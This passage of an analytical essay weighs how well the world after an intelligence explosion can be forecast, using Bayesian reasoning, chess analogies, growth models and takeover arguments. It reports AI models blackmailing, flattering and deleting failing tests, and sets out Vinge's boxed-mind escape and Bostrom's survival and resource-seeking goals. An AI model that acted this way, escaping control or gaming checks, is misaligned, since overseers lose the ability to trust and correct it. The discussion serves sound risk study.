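# What Can Be Forecast About the World After an Intelligence Explosion

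## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. It is expected to produce superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Statisticians, computer scientists, economists and philosophers have tried since the 1960s to work out what the world would be like afterwards. No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so they have had no past case to study.

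In late 2026, well-informed people give very different odds of an AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award, calls a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but adds that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", in an interview that Harford quotes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

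Part of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions, some about takeover and others about extinction. Much of it would probably remain if they all answered the same one. Motor insurers who disagree about young drivers can wait for the claims to come in, but Christiano and LeCun have no earlier intelligence explosions to check their forecasts against. By the time events had proved one of them right, the forecast would be of little use.

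### Good's argument and what it leaves open

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The explosion follows only if each round of improvement does not make the next so much harder that the gains peter out. Good's short statement of the argument does not include that premise, though Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

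Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but was much more guarded about the aftermath. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, Good wrote that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Of the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Yet the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. That is a bold forecast about the aftermath, and the argument about machine design does not support it.

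People who quote a single probability of doom, or of utopia, often run four questions together:

- Does an intelligence explosion happen at all?
- How fast does it go, and how far?
- What do the resulting systems do?
- What becomes of people?

To forecast the aftermath is to suppose that an explosion happens and then to answer the other three.

Two of Christiano's forecasts cannot be combined directly because they rest on different assumptions. In the interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a 10% chance of takeover that does not assume this. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 30%, but that is not the chance that a superintelligence, once built, takes over. For developers going at full speed, Christiano put the takeover risk "significantly"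 above 10%.

Whether AI takes over is also a separate question from whether many people die. In a Toronto lecture that Wells describes in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He then said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition. Someone could accept the takeover forecast and reject the one about deaths, or think the deaths likely without a takeover, for instance through human misuse of AI.

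### Bayes' rule

The standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$, in symbols:

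$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in a block of flats that has a fire on one evening in 10,000, so the prior odds of a fire are about 1 to 10,000. The alarm sounds on 95% of evenings with a fire and on 0.5% of evenings without one, mostly because of burnt toast. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 0.5, or 190. Multiplying the prior odds by 190 gives posterior odds of 190 to 10,000, a probability of just under 2%, so a false alarm is still far more likely than a fire.

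Suppose a neighbour thinks that a building like this one has a fire one evening in 1,000. After hearing the same alarm, the neighbour puts the odds of a fire at 190 to 1,000, or a probability of about 16%. The two people agree on how reliable the alarm is, yet their probabilities differ by more than a factor of eight. Only further evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than the other would bring them together. If a fire and burnt toast would produce a given smell equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and smelling it changes neither person's estimate.

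No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. According to an article on Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data that turned up.

### Where a starting probability comes from

The neighbours based their priors on reference classes. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an event is in a new case, based on how often it happened in them. One neighbour compared the building with all homes, and the other compared it with homes that have old wiring. Both descriptions fit the building, and fire records could show how much the wiring matters. A superintelligence also fits several descriptions, such as a new invention or a newly arrived species more capable than the residents, but there are no records of earlier superintelligences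 to show which description matters.

Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, argues in an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus that a loose comparison is better than none. Nuclear wars would differ from conventional wars in important ways, but they would probably escalate similarly, so the record of conventional wars is useful. De Neufville accepts that such comparisons become less useful as the similarity becomes less clear. People disagree about what superintelligence resembles, so a forecast about it can depend mostly on which past cases the forecaster chooses for comparison.

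A forecaster with no usable reference class may fall back on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works well for a die because its faces are alike. In other cases, the answer depends on how the forecaster describes the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes between one and ten years. If they spread probability evenly over the duration, the chance that it takes less than two years is one in nine, or about 11%. A second forecaster with the same information could instead spread probability evenly over the speed, measured as the fraction completed per year, which lies between 0.1 and 1. Taking less than two years means a speed above 0.5, which now has a chance of about 56%.

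Forecasters can check probabilities from any source by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Checking this takes many forecasts. Good thought it "more probable than not" that his machine would be built in the twentieth century, and it wasn't, but a single miss is poor evidence of bad judgement. The forecasts must also be possible to score, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing expert predictions, insists on an objective measure and a deadline. Harford observes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

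One way round this is to forecast smaller harms as well. Tetlock is part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters give odds on AI-caused losses of different sizes, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. We can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. We would still have to judge whether a good record on those forecasts carries over to the largest loss, because we can't tell that from the record.

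### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can measure them, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for any odds. Economists now call the second Knightian uncertainty. Roulette is an example of risk, and life insurance is close to one.

Many Bayesians do not accept that the distinction goes very deep. They argue that anyone can say which of two bets they would rather take, and that a person's choices among enough bets fix a probability for anything. That may be right as an account of betting, but it hides how much knowledge is behind each probability, which matters to a forecaster. One person might give 50% to heads for a coin after ten thousand tosses, and another might give 50% to heads for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Five heads in a row should barely change the first person's probability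 but change the second person's a good deal.

Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities of that model's inputs, or which consequences matter and how much. All three are in dispute for the aftermath of an intelligence explosion. There is no agreed account of how extra research by AI systems turns into more capable AI systems. Even people who share a model give probabilities that differ by large factors. People also disagree about what would count as a disaster. If everyone lived comfortably while AI systems made every important decision, some would consider it a catastrophe and others a success.

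The usual way to choose under risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and take the option with the highest total. When people don't agree on the values or probabilities, they get different totals. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed replacing the question "What will the long-term future bring?" with the question of how people can choose actions today that fit their long-term interests. They look for near-term strategies that hold up across a very wide range of plausible futures.

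### Unprecedented events that physicists tried to forecast

People can sometimes forecast an event that has no precedent. In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the heat from that fusion could spread the burning. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the bomb project, who later called the prospect "the ultimate catastrophe" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

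According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated before the first nuclear test in July 1945 that neither the temperature nor the pressure would be high enough to ignite the air. He could not rule ignition out, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The test went ahead without igniting the air.

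Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest version of the argument in a classified report the year after the test. Burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where they lacked a measurement, they chose an assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react as often as their size allows, and that each reaction contributes 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most it could. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. They conceded a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and asked for experiments. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction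 with a purpose-built accelerator and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

Theoretical predictions were less accurate in 1954. The designers of Castle Bravo, a test of a new type of hydrogen bomb, assumed that only one isotope of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed too. The yield was 2.5 times what they expected, as de Neufville recounts, and fallout exposed people in the Marshall Islands to high levels of radiation.

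The ignition problem was easier than predicting Castle Bravo's yield in one important respect, because physicists only had to show that one quantity stayed below another. They could make every doubtful assumption more pessimistic and check whether the conclusion still held. Predicting the yield required a complete list of the reactions, and theirs omitted one. Some questions about a superintelligence may have the easier form, such as how much computation a given supply of energy allows. Predicting what it would do with that computation looks much more like predicting Castle Bravo's yield, but without the well-tested physics that the bomb's designers had.

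### What a satisfactory forecast would have to do

A forecast of the aftermath should be stable across reasonable starting assumptions. If sensible people can move the answer from 11% to 56% by describing the same ignorance differently, the answer reflects the description they chose. The atmospheric ignition result was stable because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ran the calculation under two different assumptions about how often slow-moving nuclei react, and energy losses exceeded energy production under both.

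A forecast about the world after an intelligence explosion should be open to correction, meaning that some observation people could make beforehand would change it. For example, the forecast that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere could have changed if an accelerator had shown that nitrogen fuses more readily than anyone had assumed. If a forecast fits every possible finding about AI systems before the explosion, nobody can discover in advance that it is wrong.

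A forecast should also help someone decide what to do. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but never thought seriously about what sort of machine would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of that demand could have left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Likewise, if the probability of catastrophe is the same whatever a government or an AI company does, it gives them no reason to choose one action over another.

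These demands conflict. A forecast of "somewhere between 0 and 100%" is completely stable but useless. A detailed story about particular companies and years is useful to a planner, but a small change in its premises can invalidate it. Correcting a forecast also takes time, and a decision may have to be made first. In 1945 the physicists had a forecast that a measurement could have overturned, but they set off the bomb years before anyone made the measurement.

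## Vinge's claim that prediction stops at superhuman intelligence

Good remarked in passing that an ultraintelligent machine would transform society in an unimaginable way. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made that idea central to his argument. According to his own bibliography, he first published it in a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. He developed it ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. His paper there, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

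### What Vinge thought was unpredictable

Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He based this partly on speed. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can test a plan in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that minds able to run such tests at much higher speeds would make the future as different from human history as humans are from other animals.

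Vinge also pointed to science-fiction writers, who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set a galactic empire millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans. This is weak evidence, because what novelists find hard to imagine may still be predictable. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, and he compared it to the rise of humankind.

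Vinge's essay does not spell out the usual argument for why prediction stops at superhuman intelligence. If you could always predict a better chess player's next move, you could play that move yourself and would be as good as the better player. So you cannot always predict it. Similarly, anyone who could foresee every choice of a superintelligence could make those choices too, and would be as intelligent as it is.

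This argument is sound, but it only rules out predicting every choice. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. It also doesn't rule out predicting where the choices lead. The argument therefore supports a weak reading of Vinge's claim, that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's particular actions, but not the strong reading, that nobody can say anything about the world afterwards.

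Vinge's remark about discarding our models suggests the strong reading, but he made several forecasts about the world after superhuman intelligence. He thought human extinction was possible. He expected minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and machines of roughly human ability doing narrow jobs inside larger systems. He also argued that people could not keep a superhuman mind locked up. If you were confined to your house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you do, he wrote, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He didn't say what the advice would be. If he was right about the escape, we can predict what a much faster mind will achieve without knowing how, and the strong reading is false.

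The prisoner in this example only thinks faster. Vinge thought a qualitatively better mind would be stranger, since a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would probably not add up to one human insight. Even so, he believed the best guesses about the aftermath would come from thinking about such minds.

Vinge also wrote that one sign the Singularity was not coming would be a slowdown in hardware improvement in the early 2000s, caused by engineers' inability to automate the complex design work. People could therefore test his forecast that the Singularity would arrive, but he offered no similar way to test in advance his claim that our models would fail after it.

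### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the main reply to the strong reading in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the Read the Sequences website. He asked what he was predicting when he said that Garry Kasparov was a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find. His beliefs about the two players differ only in how he expects the game to end, since he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. There are vastly many of these, but the prediction still has content because a draw or a loss would count against it.

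Chess ratings put numbers on such predictions. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference $d$ between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score $E$, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that closely approximates its official tables:

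$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.91, and with an 800-point gap it rises to 0.99. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, not the opening, the position or the moves. As the gap widens, the weaker player gets worse at guessing the stronger player's moves, but the result becomes easier to predict.

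Yudkowsky's other example is a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at each junction, but can confidently predict that it will reach the airport. The passenger must believe that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city, but doesn't need to know the route or where in the city the drive begins. Yudkowsky says he can likewise predict the outcome in chess because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. To apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, a forecaster must find out what it is trying to achieve, or find a way to forecast without knowing.

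### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that problem in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that almost any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. People therefore could not infer its goal from its intelligence alone, but Bostrom described three ways they might still predict its behaviour.

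One way to predict what a superintelligent system will do depends on how competent its designers are. If they can reliably give the system the goal they choose, and the goal doesn't change, we can predict that the system will pursue it. We might even be able to do this before the system exists, by asking who will build it and what they will want.

Another basis for prediction is inheritance from a human. A detailed computer copy of a person's brain might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after being enhanced to superhuman ability. Bostrom cautioned that copying or enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

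The remaining route is the most ambitious, because it needs almost no knowledge of the final goal. Some things are useful for nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them. Bostrom called these convergent instrumental goals, and discussed five:

- **Survival.** An agent that still exists later can do more towards a goal that lies in the future.
- **Keeping its present goals.** If the agent's goals change, its future self will stop working towards what it wants now.
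- **Better thinking.** More knowledge and better reasoning usually lead to better decisions.
- **Better technology.** It lets the agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy.
- **Resources.** Matter and energy can serve almost any project, including defences and backup copies.

Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that has nothing better to do and loses nothing relevant by checking would keep doing it.

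Bostrom noted exceptions to most of the goals on the list. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not bother to learn more if it could get reliable advice. If rivals had already claimed the resources, a late starter might gain nothing by expanding. He also conceded that convergent goals do not make behaviour easy to predict, since a superintelligence could pursue them by methods that no human has thought of. His argument therefore fits the weak reading of Vinge. It is informal, though others have tried to prove versions of it formally.

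The airport example shows that predicting from convergent goals offers much less than knowing the driver's actual goal. A passenger who has no idea where the driver is going can still predict that the driver will stop for petrol, but not where the car will end up. To predict the fate of humanity from convergent goals, a forecaster needs the further premise that the pursuit of those goals would itself decide what happens to people.

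### The claim that the endpoint is easier to foresee than the path

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, add that step in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they answer that only some aspects of its behavior are impossible to predict. They could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 without being at least as good at chess as it is, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. Likewise, they expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will become easier to predict that the systems will achieve their goals, even as their exact actions become harder to predict.

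Yudkowsky and Soares's book distinguishes easy forecasts from hard ones, and Quirk quotes its examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* It is safe to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody can say which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can say where each molecule will be ten minutes later. Part of the book tells a story in which an AI causes human extinction, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer as a forecast. *Resources for Part II*, also on the website, points out that a sequence of plausible events soon becomes improbable. If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of going as told, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the ending because they think that most of the other possible stories end the same way.

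MIRI's *The Problem* argues at greater length that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals persistently, because solving long and difficult problems requires that. With current training methods, those goals will very probably not be the ones its developers intended. For a wide range of goals, the superintelligence will want more resources and control. People depend on air, water, food and sunlight that it could put to other uses, and they could threaten it by building a rival. *The Problem* also predicts that the superintelligence will win any conflict. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

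Despite this confidence, MIRI thinks it is hopeless to guess a superintelligence's final goal, just as nobody watching early evolution could have guessed that humans would enjoy slapstick comedy. It also says that predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today". But it rejects the inference that good and bad outcomes are therefore equally likely, since a lottery ticket also either wins or loses, and losing is far more likely.

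MIRI is right about that inference, but the lottery example assumes that no outcome is favoured, which is disputed for AI. We know a ticket will probably lose because we know how many combinations there are and that the draw favours none of them. Training does not draw an AI system's goals at random from all possible goals. To judge whether it favours goals that people could live with, we need to know how training works as well as how many goals are possible.

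### How far the comparison with chess holds

A chess player's rating helps you predict the result because you know the player is trying to win. If a superhuman player might be trying to win, to lose, or to get a knight into a particular corner, you couldn't predict the result from its rating. You could perhaps predict that it would try to keep control of the board, because control helps with most of those aims, but not much more. Control of the board corresponds here to Bostrom's convergent goals.

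Chess ratings also rest on results from many games, and the formula has been right often enough for people to trust it, but it has limits at the extremes. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) treat the rating gap behind a perfect score as indeterminate, because someone who wins every game might be 800 points stronger or 2,000. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, calculated a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating the top player Magnus Carlsen, then added that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. When a model gives a chance that small, something it leaves out may well be more likely. A superintelligence would have no rating for contests with humanity, since no such contests have taken place.

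Both players in an ordinary game also start with equal forces, and a superhuman program's advantage shrinks when it starts with less. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games played in November 2025 between strong human players and a superhuman chess program that began without one of its rooks. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. The program played at the speed of a game lasting a few minutes and faced up to 12 opponents at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. A player rated 2321 would be expected to get the same score against these opponents, whose average rating was 2166. titotal estimates the rating of the full-strength program Stockfish 14 at 3549, which would mean an expected score above 99.9% against the same field.

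The handicap was barely large enough for people to win. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some lost with 92%. Time to think also mattered. In games of about three minutes a side, the same program, again without a rook, had a performance rating of 2909 against some of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero estimates that slower play makes a difference of about 600 points, slightly more than the usual estimate.

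The program also often accepts an early draw by repetition when the human starts well, because its settings assume that an opponent is good enough to score 50% against it at the given odds. Weaker players took those draws, while stronger players kept playing. The program therefore performed better against titled players, at 2417, than against the field as a whole. Someone who knew only that it was superhuman and played to win would have expected it to do better against the weaker players.

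Even in chess, people have misjudged what a handicap is worth. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that the program AlphaZero would play at a rating of about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. The developers of Leela Chess Zero now report that a human needs to be close to the strength of an international master, one level below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against their program without its queen. The estimate and the report are not strictly comparable, because the developers tuned Leela for handicap play and because long games suit humans better. But the estimate relied on a standard rule for the value of the pieces, which was a poor guide to a kind of play that few people had studied.

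Nobody has a comparable rule for the real world. At the start of a conflict with a superintelligence, people would own the power stations, the factories and the computers it runs on. That advantage might be worth a rook or a queen, or very little if they had already handed over control. MIRI argues that real life favours the AI more than chess does, because there are far more ways to attack. But the outcome in real life also depends on more things that neither side controls. MIRI accepts, for example, that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time.

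### Whether anyone could find out that the forecast is wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three critics at the AI company Mechanize, think the forecast fails for a different reason. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have no testable theory. They ask for a theory that makes correct predictions about earlier systems, not for evidence from an actual superintelligence, which would be unreasonable to demand.

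Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human-like motives better. They also noted, in November 2025, that millions of people used AI every day and rarely if ever caught a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour little weight, because developers train models to seem friendly whatever the models' motives are. Barnett and colleagues answer that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

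The cookie example shows that behaviour which fits a sinister theory does not make the theory likely. The example is convincing because we have long experience of colleagues and know that hardly any of them are poisoners, so the prior probability of poisoning is very low. We have no such record for superintelligent systems, so we can't use one to justify a low prior for them.

The reassuring forecast is also hard to test. If one person expects a superintelligence to be safe, another expects it to be deadly, and both expect the same behaviour from every weaker system, then anything they observe beforehand is equally likely under both forecasts. Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem by making a claim about current systems. They say training adjusts a neural network in fine detail, much as learning adjusts a brain, so what developers train for is a good guide to what they get. This in effect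 defends Bostrom's route to prediction through the designers' competence, and their point about human-like behaviour resembles his route through inheritance.

Defenders of MIRI's view reply more specifically that good results from weak systems may not carry over to stronger ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one of them compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and however much experience its keepers gain while it is small, their methods must work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. An opponent in the same discussion accepts that the situations before and after that point differ, but says this alone doesn't make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The opponent argues that showing safety methods will fail requires naming a difference that matters, such as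 AI systems already working against their developers, which might hide a problem until they were able to win.

The defender points out that methods were already failing in 2025, when one of Anthropic's models deleted the tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code. The opponent says that if developers found methods that worked against such cheating, and those methods kept working as models slowly improved, they would probably keep working through another tenfold increase in effective computing power. How well fixes carry over from one generation of models to the next is therefore evidence that both sides accept. It can't settle whether the fixes will hold once a system is able to take over, because there will be no earlier case of that.

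### Forecasts that depend on a known goal and a large advantage

The reply to Vinge still allows a conditional forecast. If a system has a known goal, and its advantage is large enough to make up for a poor starting position, it will probably reach that goal by steps that nobody foresaw. For the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, each of those conditions is in dispute. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These correspond closely to the goal, the advantage and the starting position.

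A calculation shows how much depends on the goal. Suppose that a superintelligence exists and its advantage is overwhelming. If its goal is incompatible with human survival, people die out with a probability of 99%. If its goal is compatible, they die out with a probability of 1%. Writing $p$ for the probability that the goal is incompatible, the overall chance of extinction is

$$0.99\,p + 0.01\,(1 - p)$$

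Someone who puts $p$ at 10% gets a chance of about 11%, and someone who puts it at 90% gets about 89%. Their forecasts differ by 78 points, even though they could agree completely about Kasparov, Stockfish and the drive to the airport. Making the system more capable, so that the 99% becomes 99.9%, raises the first person's answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

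## Extrapolating the long record of economic growth

Some economists forecast the world after an intelligence explosion by projecting forward thousands of years of economic growth, without asking what a superintelligence would want. Output grows far faster now than it did in the Middle Ages, so growth has accelerated before, and AI might make it accelerate again. The past acceleration can be read as a few sudden jumps or as one continuous curve, and both readings lead to startling forecasts.

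### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides history into long periods, or growth modes, in which output doubled at regular intervals. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits three modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He also compares them with earlier growth in the size of the largest animal brains.

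| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column is 6.3 years divided by each of the past speed-ups. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision is misleading because only two of the speed-ups are changes from one economy to another, which is a very small reference class. The third is a change from brains to economies.

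Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time either. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his fitted curve, the industrial mode was still gradually taking over from farming and would later reach its full speed of almost 12% growth a year.

Hanson also tried a simpler curve that adds the modes together. It needed a fourth mode, but it had the same number of adjustable parameters and fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. With that curve, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The narrow range in the table therefore greatly understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out the choice between two curves that fit almost equally well. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced his early results, gave a range of one month to four years.

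Hanson restated the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He started from the 15-year doubling time and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times, and forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. His forecast fits the 6.3-year figure better.

The date of the next jump is even less certain than its size. Output doubled about nine times during the hunting mode and between seven and eight times during farming. By 2000 it had already doubled more than nine times in the industrial mode, so by this count the next jump was overdue. Hanson got a future date, 2072, only by comparing the industrial mode with the growth of brains, which doubled 16 times. He checked his method by fitting the curve to data up to 1900. The fitted curve predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, and actual growth was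 37-fold, but the estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that the method is better at predicting growth speeds than dates. This check covers only growth within a mode, not a jump to a new one.

Hanson thinks the most likely cause of another jump is machines that can replace human workers, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Factories could produce these machines much faster than families can raise new workers. He says machines about as capable as people would be enough to cause the jump, so his forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

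### An equation that reaches infinity

The other reading of history uses a single curve, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If $y$ is world output and $t$ is time in years,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y^{1+b}$$

The growth rate is then $a\,y^{b}$. When $b$ is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate. When $b$ is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles, and when $b$ is 0.5, it rises by about 41%. For positive $b$, and output $y_0$ at the start, the solution is

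$$y(t) = \left(y_0^{-b} - a b t\right)^{-1/b}$$

The bracket shrinks as time passes. When it reaches zero, output is infinite, which happens at

$$t^* = \frac{y_0^{-b}}{ab}$$

Suppose we measure output so that today's level is 1, and the economy is growing at 2% a year, so $a$ is 0.02. Output becomes infinite in 50 years if the exponent $b$ is 1, and in 100 years if $b$ is 0.5. The wait is inversely proportional to $b$, and the value of $b$ comes largely from guesses about the ancient world.

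In this equation, any positive $b$, however small, leads to infinity in finite time. A forecaster who uses it and finds that growth has accelerated must therefore predict an explosion, and the data affect only the predicted date.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They apparently meant the prediction as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

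### Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of output

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), developed the fullest version of this approach in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). He added random shocks to the equation. Each shock affects everything after it, so a plague might delay later inventions by centuries. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found an exponent of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

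In the fitted model, output has an even chance of becoming infinite by 2047. Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side of that date. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in $10^{69}$. This figure is so small because it is calculated by assuming the equation is correct, and any reasonable doubt about the equation would make the chance far larger.

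Other data give other dates:

| Data used in the fit | Median year of infinite output (or population) |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (Roodman's preferred version) | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
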